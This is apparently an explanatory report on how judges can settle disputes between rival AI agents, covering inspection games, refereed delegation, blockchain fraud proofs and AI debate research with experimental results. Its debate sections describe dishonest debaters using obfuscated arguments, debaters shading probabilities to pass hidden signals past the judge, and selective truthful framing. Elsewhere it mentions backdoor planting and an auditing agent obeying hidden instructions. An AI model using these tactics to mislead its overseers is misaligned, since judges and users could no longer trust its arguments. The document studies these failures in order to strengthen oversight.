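Opposed parties also spend money on persuasion. *Common law versus civil law* (2008), a blog post, quotes an illustration by the economist Gordon Tullock. If each side in an American court case supplies 45% of the resources and the government supplies 10%, then 55% of the resources go towards the right result and 45% towards the wrong one. If the government instead supplies 90% and each party 5%, as Tullock imagined for an inquisitorial court, 95% go towards the right result.

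Tullock assumed these percentages without measuring them. They also describe effort, not outcomes, since a misleading argument may fail or prompt the other side to find better evidence. The waste is still real, and Zywicki's *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law* explains it as rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to win a transfer instead of producing anything. Zywicki finds Tullock's critique of adversarial procedure fairly strong on both theoretical and empirical grounds, and judges a procedure by the cost of its errors plus the cost of running it. By that standard, a rival audit that is slightly more accurate than a neutral one could still be the worse choice if it costs more to run.

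Attacking the other side's evidence can do harm too. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a party that tests its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something. Without appropriate safeguards, this made the court's decisions worse. One reason, given in an earlier version, *Cross-Examination* (2021), is that both parties become less likely to gather information. An auditing agent that puts its effort into casting doubt on the supplier's records could therefore leave the judge with less information.

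### Claims that nobody can check, and facts that nobody wants out

All of this is much harder when the parties can lie. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on interested parties when they are well informed and the burden of misreporting is enough to deter it. If the supplier and the buyer can both forge test records without effort or penalty, the arbitrator learns nothing from their contradictory records.

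Evidence that can be faked can still be useful, though. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico proposed a model in which the effort needed to produce evidence depends on how the party behaved. A supplier that tested its module can easily hand over thousands of lines of raw logs, while one that skipped the test has to invent them. If inventing them takes more effort than testing, suppliers will test. Language models weaken this mechanism considerably because they make plausible logs easy to invent. Evidence that is still hard to fake, such as a signature from an independent laboratory, therefore becomes more valuable.

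Opposed interests also don't ensure that a rival will report a problem when disclosure would hurt both sides. Suppose the firm has already installed the module in its own product when it discovers that the module leaks customers' data. Proving this would win a $3,000 refund from the supplier, but telling customers and repairing the damage would cost the firm $50,000. The firm and the supplier both prefer silence and could keep quiet with or without an agreement, and the customers are not there to object. An auditing agent that faithfully served the firm would not help the customers, however good it was at finding leaks.

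### Why some cheating survives

So far the buyer's agent has been willing to investigate. But checking costs money, and most checks find nothing. Economists call the resulting problem an *inspection game*.

The firm decides whether to check a delivery while the supplier decides whether to cheat, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Unchecked cheating costs the firm 40 and gains the supplier 10. A check costs the firm 2, always catches cheating and prevents the loss. A supplier caught cheating loses the gain and pays a fine of 90 to a third party such as the marketplace.

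| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | Firm −2, supplier 0 | Firm −2, supplier −90 |
| Firm doesn't check | Firm 0, supplier 0 | Firm −40, supplier +10 |

In the only equilibrium, both the firm and the supplier are unpredictable. If the firm always checks, the supplier stays honest, so the checks are wasted and the firm stops. The supplier then starts cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again.

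The rate of cheating follows from the firm's choice between checking and not checking. A check costs 2. If the supplier cheats with probability *q*, not checking costs an expected 40*q*. The firm is indifferent when 40*q* = 2, so *q* is 5%. The firm would always check if cheating were more common than that, and would never check if it were less common.

The firm checks just often enough that the supplier expects to gain nothing by cheating. If the firm checks with probability *p*, cheating earns the supplier 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* on average, and honesty earns zero. The two are equal when 10 = 100*p*, so *p* is 10%. In general, the cheating rate is the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents, and the checking rate is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the fine.

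The formula for how often the supplier cheats doesn't include the fine. If the marketplace raises the fine from 90 to 190, cheating becomes less attractive at first, but the firm responds by checking less, until it checks only 5% of deliveries. The supplier then cheats as often as before, and slightly more of the cheating goes undetected. Making checks cheaper does reduce cheating, because the firm will then check on weaker suspicion, and the supplier has to cheat less to avoid provoking more checks.

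| Change to the example | Supplier cheats | Firm checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% |
| Fine rises from 90 to 190 | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a check falls from 2 to 1 | 2.5% | 10% |
| A check catches only half of all cheating | 10% | 20% |
| The fine of 90 goes to the firm | 1.5% | 10% |

An AI agent that can read a test report for a few cents makes many more checks worth doing. But a check that fails half the time, perhaps because the agent believes a false explanation or obeys a hidden instruction, doubles the rate of cheating. An agent that halves both the cost and the reliability of a check therefore leaves the rate of cheating unchanged.

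If the firm receives the fine, it profits from catching a cheat, so a higher fine does reduce cheating. But the firm also has a strong reason to accuse honest suppliers, so this rule is safe only when the judge can reliably tell a real finding from an invented one.

The strange result about fines also depends on the firm deciding afresh each time. If the firm could commit in advance to checking a random 11% of deliveries, and the supplier could see that the commitment was real, cheating would lose money on average and the supplier would stay honest. The firm would spend an average of 0.22 per delivery, compared with an expected cost of 2 in the original game. Higher fines would then help, by reducing the number of checks needed. But once the supplier is honest, every check looks like a waste, so the firm is tempted to skip them. Software may be better than people at keeping such a commitment,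 because an owner can fix an agent's checking rule in advance. The supplier would still need a way to know the firm hadn't secretly changed the rule.

### Many buyers of the same module

A supplier usually sells the same module to many firms. If one firm finds a flaw and publishes it, that protects all the others, so each firm would prefer that somebody else do the checking.

Suppose twenty firms are considering a module that has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw that would cost each firm 40. The expected loss is 8 per firm, or 160 altogether. A thorough security review costs 100. The review is well worth it for the group, but no single firm will pay 100 to avoid an expected loss of 8.

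Firms may fail to run even a cheap check. If a check costs 2, a firm on its own would certainly run it. With twenty firms that can't coordinate, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to check about 7% of the time, which leaves a 23% chance that nobody checks. With two firms, that chance is 6%. Adding potential auditors therefore makes the flaw more likely to go unnoticed, just as bystanders in a crowd may each assume that someone else has called an ambulance.

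The same thing can happen among parties who already know the facts. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, parties can leave disclosure to each other, and adding a party can make the decision-maker worse off. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, they found the opposite under some conditions, with each party's openness encouraging the others to be open.

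The twenty firms could each pay 5 to commission the review together. That would solve the free-riding problem, but the reviewer would then work for all the buyers, which would make it more like an ordinary inspector.

### What a seller will pay to prove

Twenty separate checks would be unnecessary if the supplier provided convincing evidence once. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses when sellers will do so. In its theoretical model, a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent each estimate what a product is worth to the buyer. The seller and buyer set rules for their agents beforehand and can't override those rules during the deal without cost.

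Two honest agents can fail to trade even when they follow the same rule. Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep 20% of the product's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay no more than 72. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about the value. Xie therefore distinguishes *signal evidence*, which reveals what the seller's agent learned about the product's value, from *execution evidence*, which shows that the agent followed its promised pricing rule.

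The buying agent in this model pays for evidence only when the evidence could change its decision and is worth more than it costs. A high price doesn't always justify an inspection. If only sellers with a high estimate charge that price, the buyer can infer the estimate from the price, and evidence about the signal would add nothing.

The two principals' rules can also cycle, much like the choices in the inspection game. If the seller gives its agent wide discretion over price, the buyer responds by setting strict limits. Those limits can make restraint the better choice for the seller. Once the seller shows restraint, the buyer can relax its limits, and the seller is again tempted to give its agent wide discretion.

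Execution evidence can sometimes break this pattern. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the product is worth either 1 or 3, and the buyer can insist on keeping either 5% or 25% of its estimated value. Without the evidence, the seller prices freely and the buyer insists on 25%. Adding it leads the seller to hold back and the buyer to accept 5%, which raises the seller's payoff from about 0.85 to 1.10. The seller would therefore pay up to 0.24 for the ability to prove its restraint. The model makes convenient assumptions, so these figures should not be expected to carry over to a real market. But it is plausible that a buyer that can verify how the other agent behaves has less need of crude limits on its own agent.

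The seller still considers only its own gain when it decides how much to verify. Suppose a certificate would cost a supplier 5 and bring in extra sales worth 3, while saving each of twenty buyers a check that costs 2. The supplier won't buy the certificate, although it would save the buyers 40 in total. Xie finds that sellers verify too little in cases like this, where the benefits go to buyers or other market users and nobody passes them back to the seller.

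Sellers can also provide too much evidence. Suppose the supplier pays 3 for genuine evidence that the module is especially valuable to one particular firm. The firm's agent rightly believes it and pays 5 more for a module it would have bought anyway. The supplier gains 2 and the firm loses 5, so together they lose the 3 spent on the evidence.

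## How can a weaker judge settle a dispute between two AI agents?

The arbitrator in the refund dispute needed no expertise because the evidence was only ten signed records. Other disputes depend on material far too large for a judge to review, such as a program run with billions of operations or an argument that a whole codebase is safe. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed procedures for such disputes, in which the two opposing parties do the laborious work and the judge checks one small piece of it.

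The idea began as a mathematical model called a refereed game. A judge with limited computing time exchanges private messages with two parties that have unlimited computing power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige and Kilian with working out which problems such a judge can settle. With one round of messages, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With many rounds, the judge can settle any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Both results assume that the party with the right answer follows the rules.

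### Searching for the first disagreement

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) made this model usable for a person with a weak computer. The person gives the same program to several servers, and if their answers differ, a search finds which are wrong.

Suppose the firm and its supplier agree on a security test that runs in 1,024 steps. Their agents run it on the same module from the same starting point, and the supplier's agent reports a pass while the firm's agent reports a failure. After each step, an agent can summarise the state of the computer's memory with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the state does. The judge asks both agents for their hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the two runs first differed in the second half of the test, and if they don't, the runs first differed in the first half.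 The judge can then discard the other half and ask again at the midpoint of the steps that remain.

| Round | State compared after step | Hashes match? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
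| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The agents now agree on the state after step 699 and disagree on the state after step 700. The judge runs that one step and rules against the agent whose hash doesn't match the result. An agent that ran the test correctly can't lose, because every hash it gave was right. If the agents build their hashes as a tree (a *Merkle tree*), the judge doesn't need a copy of the whole memory, because an agent can reveal only the piece that step 700 uses and prove that it belongs to the agreed state. A test of a million steps would take twenty rounds, and the judge would still run only one step.

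Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proved that the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. They also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

If both agents are dishonest, the judge may side with one that got step 700 right but cheated elsewhere. The steps must also give identical results every time they are run, or two honest runs would produce different hashes and the search would end at a harmless difference. Both sides must be able to run the program, which the firm can't do until it has the module.

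### Fraud proofs and deposits

Blockchains already use this kind of search with a lot of money at stake. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. The Arbitrum network processes transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain, then reports the results to Ethereum. Rerunning every transaction on Ethereum would eliminate the savings, so Ethereum accepts a reported result unless somebody disputes it.

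Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* describes how the two sides in a dispute repeatedly split their claims, first down to a block of transactions and then to smaller and smaller groups of steps, until one step remains for Ethereum to check. According to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025), BoLD went live on Arbitrum's two main chains in February 2025. Arbitrum's *BoLD* explains that anyone who knows the correct result can challenge a false one within 6.4 days.

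Deposits discourage false claims. Whoever reports a result locks up money and loses all of it if the result proves invalid. Arbitrum (2024) based the recommended amount on the harm a malicious party could do just by causing delay. The network then held about $3.4 billion, so at an annual return of 5%, an extra week's wait would cost its users about $3.27 million. It therefore recommended a deposit of more than $3.7 million. Challengers also put up money, to keep them from flooding the system with baseless disputes. Arbitrum proposed 1,110 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for taking a dispute all the way to the end, refunded if the challenger is right.

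Deposits don't ensure that anyone is paying attention. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that the arrangement assumes at least one honest, diligent validator with enough motivation to start a dispute, which is the same problem as in the inspection game. An honest party can also run out of money if an attacker opens many disputes at once. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) addresses this by paying the winner of each round before the next one starts, so that the winnings fund more disputes. An honest party that fights one dispute in the first round and doubles the number each round can defeat 1,023 opponents in ten rounds without increasing its own deposit.

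### When the program is an AI model

The same search can settle whether a company trained or ran an AI model as it claimed. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to two computing providers. A lazy provider might stop training early, and a malicious one might plant a backdoor.

Verde's search has two phases. The first finds the training step at which the providers' models began to differ. Hashing a large model after every step takes too long, so the providers save the model only at intervals, then rerun the disputed interval and save more often within it. With 20 saved copies at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. The second phase finds the first mathematical operation in that step on which the providers differ, such as a single matrix multiplication. If they disagree about which operation comes next or which numbers go into it, the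 judge can settle the dispute from the agreed design and the hashes. The judge has to calculate something only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and the calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Disputes are hard to settle because two honest providers often get slightly different numbers for the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer rounds to whole numbers, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, and the total is 1,001. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and different chips split them differently, so they add the numbers in different orders.

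Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order wherever it affects the result. This slows the work down. On one A100 chip, a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 58% longer to run and 67% longer to train. On an older T4 chip, the increases were 218% and 374%. Even with this slowdown, the total computation was less than ten times that of the original job. A cryptographic proof, which needs no second provider, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. RepOps worked only for models on a single chip, while companies train large models on thousands.

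This approach suits a client that hires two providers better than a firm dealing with its supplier, because both providers receive the model and the data. A supplier that keeps its sales agent's model secret won't give the firm a copy to rerun, so the firm can't start a search. A search also shows only that a program produced a certain output, and the firm may care more about whether the output is any good.

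*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a partial answer to both problems. In the paper, a buyer has to choose between two models it can't look inside, and finding the true result for even one case is expensive. The paper's example is software that predicts how proteins interact, where checking a prediction can require making the proteins and imaging them. In the simplest version, the buyer picks a sample of cases and asks two competing parties for each model's prediction and the true result. If their reports agree, the buyer accepts them. If they differ, the buyer checks one disputed value, which takes at most one experiment, and then relies on whichever party got it right.

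A more elaborate version finds a model whose error is at most slightly larger than that of the better of the two competing models, even when both are so accurate that a random sample would rarely show any difference. But the competing parties may need exponential computing time, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this. Their proofs assume that one party is honest, but the researchers suggest that large enough rewards for winning and harsh enough penalties for provable contradictions could replace that assumption, which would make the method more useful between real competitors.

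### Debate

When the disputed step is a matter of judgment, such as whether a flaw is severe or a design choice is reasonable, no machine can rerun it to settle the dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such questions in 2018, as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. Two systems argue opposite sides in a zero-sum game. Each can focus on one part of the other's case, then on a smaller part of that, until the dispute is small enough for a person to decide.

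*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weaker judge could settle a dispute about software. One agent writes a large change to a program, and a second agent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first agent defends the function by tracing its steps. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's live system uses a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

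According to a theorem in the 2018 proposal, a judge with limited computing time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters argue perfectly. For example, the debaters might disagree about whether White can force a win within 40 moves from some position in a board game. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe. But if one perfect player takes White and another takes Black, the judge only has to watch a single game and see whether White wins in time.

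The theorem therefore depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the honest debater has to work out which of its opponent's claims is false, and that this can be much harder than making the claims.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described the resulting failure in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers that could be factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to identify the false claim,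 and much of modern encryption relies on that being infeasible. If the honest debater guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that has no factors, and the dishonest debater wins.

In refereed delegation, the honest party has run the whole program and recorded every state, so it can always point to where the other side went wrong. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no such record. If one claim in ten is false at each level and the debate has six levels, guessing finds the flaw in one debate in a million. In Barnes's work, obfuscation also emerged in practice without anyone setting out to produce it.

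In *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, the first debater must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the rules for arguments with uncertain steps. At each step, the first debater states the probability that the step's answer is yes. The debaters then draw a random number that neither controls to turn the probability into a yes or no, and the argument continues from there. The second debater can stop the argument at any step by objecting to the probability. The judge then samples that step many times, and the first debater loses if its figure was too far off. If nobody objects, the final answer stands.

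An honest debater can win under these rules with a realistic amount of computing, and the judge examines only one step. This guarantee holds only if small errors in individual steps have a limited effect on the conclusion and the argument is short enough to write out in full. For software, writing it out would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. The numbers in the proof are also far from practical. Even in the most favourable case that Holland and colleagues' theorems cover, the judge takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step.

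### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, first presented in 2025, also lets the debaters skip most of the argument. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The second, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the final claim. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more the larger the error was.

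In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but that he doesn't know which. He gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, but her overall claim almost no chance. To profit, Alice must find a badly wrong estimate. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, his error falls to about one point.

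Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all her smaller claims correctly and her argument is *stable*. They also prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low, even if her argument is unstable, but he may need much more computing than she does. The bound on his computing grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims at each level, and with ten claims per level it includes a factor of about a billion.

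An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so the argument is fairly stable. A mathematical proof usually isn't, because one wrong step invalidates it. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the procedure can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also had to correct the definition of stability after three of them found an error in an earlier version that made the main theorem wrong.

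The guarantee holds on average over many questions, which is enough for training an AI system but less reassuring to a firm with one large dispute. The guarantee also requires Bob to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

### Picking a claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler procedure that removes both limitations. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

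Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result and Bob's chance of finding it might be as low as one in 50, so he can reject her argument as too fragile.

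*Fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ, measures fragility. At each level, if the current claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another false claim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. An honest Alice with a good enough argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and rule against her the first time she loses. About 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a lie. If each claim had 99 parts at every level, checking them all would mean judging more than 970,000 claims.

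Honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other debate procedure can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. These results still depend on Alice having a stable argument and on the person judging the final claim correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people and models judge well.

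The stability condition is a serious restriction for a software buyer. "The module withstood all ten attacks" is false if even one attack succeeded, so ρ is 10. "None of the module's 400 functions has a serious flaw" has a ρ of 400, and Li and colleagues' result implies that a reliable judge would have to check on the order of 400 functions. Many security claims have this form, and the firm would do better to test them directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

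### True arguments with another purpose

A debater that never lies can still choose which truths to tell. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right and wins, but it picks evidence suggesting that poor maintenance caused the damage, though nobody asked the judge to decide the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame.

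Holland and colleagues model a debater with a second aim as maximising its performance in the debate plus some multiple of its success at that aim. They study a version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where the first debater has to state a probability at every step. The judge tolerates small errors, so the debater can shift its probabilities all slightly up or all slightly down to signal something unrelated to the question. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly change its chance of winning, but the information they convey builds up over the debate.

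That channel is narrow. The information it carries grows with the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shading. In the most favourable case for the judge's workload, the safe amount of shading is less than 1/2,400 per step, so a clear signal would take millions of steps. Holland and colleagues also show that the channel can be narrowed further by letting the second debater object to a persistent drift across many steps as well as to a single bad figure, though this gives the judge more work. The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem, because an agent can create an impression with only a few well-chosen facts, and no drift test applies to those.

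In the software dispute, the firm's agent might find five real flaws, any of which would win the refund. It could present the one that makes the supplier look negligent, to help the firm in a later lawsuit.

### When the debaters have rival owners

The debate theorems come from work on training, where one developer runs both debaters and decides what each gains by winning. Rival owners also have interests outside the debate. A supplier might rather lose a dispute over a $3,000 refund than reveal a flaw that affects all its customers, and a firm might start a dispute it expects to lose in order to delay a payment.

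A deposit can offset some of these outside stakes, but the amount needed depends on how often the procedure catches a lie. Suppose a false ruling is worth $50,000 to the supplier. If a single debate catches the lie once in 64 times, the deposit would have to exceed $3.15 million to make lying unprofitable. If the judge repeats the debate until the chance of catching the lie is 95%, about $2,600 is enough. Someone also has to estimate how much a false ruling is worth to the supplier, who has an incentive to understate it.

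The two sides can also settle privately. Kol and Raz assume that the competing parties don't communicate, but a firm and its supplier can. In Verde, the judge steps in only when the answers differ, so it never examines a false answer that both providers agree on. Arbitrum reduces this risk by letting anyone challenge a result. Previously, only a fixed list of validators could do so, and Arbitrum acknowledged that they could collude, leaving users with no recourse except its security council. A private contract usually has only one counterparty, and nobody else has the standing or the records to object.

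Finally, one side may control the judge. A supplier might own the marketplace that hears the dispute, or provide the model that decides it. Arun and colleagues let the client act as judge, which is reasonable when the client only wants a correct result, but not when the client is a party to the dispute. Refereed delegation still offers some protection, because anyone with the agreed state can rerun step 700 and show that the ruling was wrong. The losing side can't check a ruling that a flaw is "not severe" in this way, because there is no computation to rerun. A firm that has to use its supplier's marketplace should therefore try to agree in advance on tests that both sides can repeat, and leave as little as possible to the judge's opinion.

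## Does hearing both sides help judges in experiments?

The debate theorems assume that whoever judges the last small claim gets it right. A confident tone or prior beliefs can sway real judges. Researchers have therefore run debates on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge picks the right answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears one expert argue for one answer, with no opponent. The expert typically defends the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who needs an expert can't tell in advance whether the expert is right. In the software dispute, consultancy would mean that the marketplace judge hears only the supplier's agent. Researchers also have the judge answer alone, because debate is only worth running if the judge does better with it than without help.

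### When the judge can't see the evidence

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did.

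Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it, while the judge saw only their arguments. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

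In these debates, software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. The marked quotations were verifiable claims, like the laboratory's signed records in the refund dispute.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tried nine tasks, and in six of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when only the debaters could see a text, but otherwise made little or no difference. Even when debate helped, the judge did better if it was given the text to read. Much of the benefit in these early experiments therefore seems to have come from getting evidence to the judge, which is encouraging for disputes about records and less so for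 disputes about expert opinion.

The researchers also let the expert choose which answer to defend. When the expert argued unopposed, the judge was equally convinced whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting a wrong choice, though slightly more likely to doubt a right one.

### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief that a judge already holds. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three turns, with up to 100 words per turn.

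The researchers first asked people a general question about the subject, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. About half of each group began with the wrong belief. Each person then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. The experiments produced 507 human judgments, and each person saw only one debate.

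Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages fit 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. With so few people, its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, so the improvement is stronger evidence than the final score.

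Confident people were right more often. In the debate and group-discussion conditions combined, people were right 61.3% of the time overall after the debate, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time. A marketplace could accept a human judge's verdict when the judge is confident and order more tests when the judge is unsure.

Model judges gave mixed results. These are the scores for people and for four of the models, which judged without any belief planted in their instructions:

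| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The models started much higher, probably because their training data included many of the facts. Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief. Among these judges, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instructions were both to hold the belief and to give it up for good reasons, so these changes may reflect how each model follows instructions more than how it weighs evidence.

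The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change what the judge already believes. That would explain why the model judges that couldn't see the science-fiction stories gained so much.

Using several human judges helped, as long as they voted. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, the best result for people under any procedure. These figures come from grouping individual answers afterwards, not from a separate experiment. Having people discuss the debate with each other instead added nothing.

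Panels of models gained little. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference, and requiring three copies of one model to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only in seven-judge panels that combined different models and assigned them personas, where it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A marketplace is therefore probably wasting money if it pays for more copies of the same judge.

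### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to a product audit. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its answer. A second copy of that model acts as critic and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the answer, then rules on whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

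They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
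| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct answers about as often as before, which is the improvement a software buyer would most want.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The judge also has to check the critic's objection, for instance by working through a proposed counterexample, rather than just report that the critic disagreed. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. For the gpt-oss judge, the figure was 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31%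 with one, so the critic seems to have replaced checking that the judge would otherwise have done.

This is a plausible hypothesis more than an established rule, because the experiment had only five pairings. Both conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Still, a marketplace could test for both in advance by giving its judge and a buyer's agent some modules with known flaws. It would need to repeat the test whenever the buyer switched agents.

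Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed all the rebuttals, the successful judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For many disputes, one answer, one critique and one verdict may be enough, which would make rival audits much cheaper. But the critics in this experiment were free to agree and gained nothing by objecting, unlike a buyer's agent seeking a refund.

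### Critics that learn to win

Training can reward a critic for objecting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that one early attempt to train debaters against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy by about 4%. More recent work has looked at what happens to the judge as training continues.

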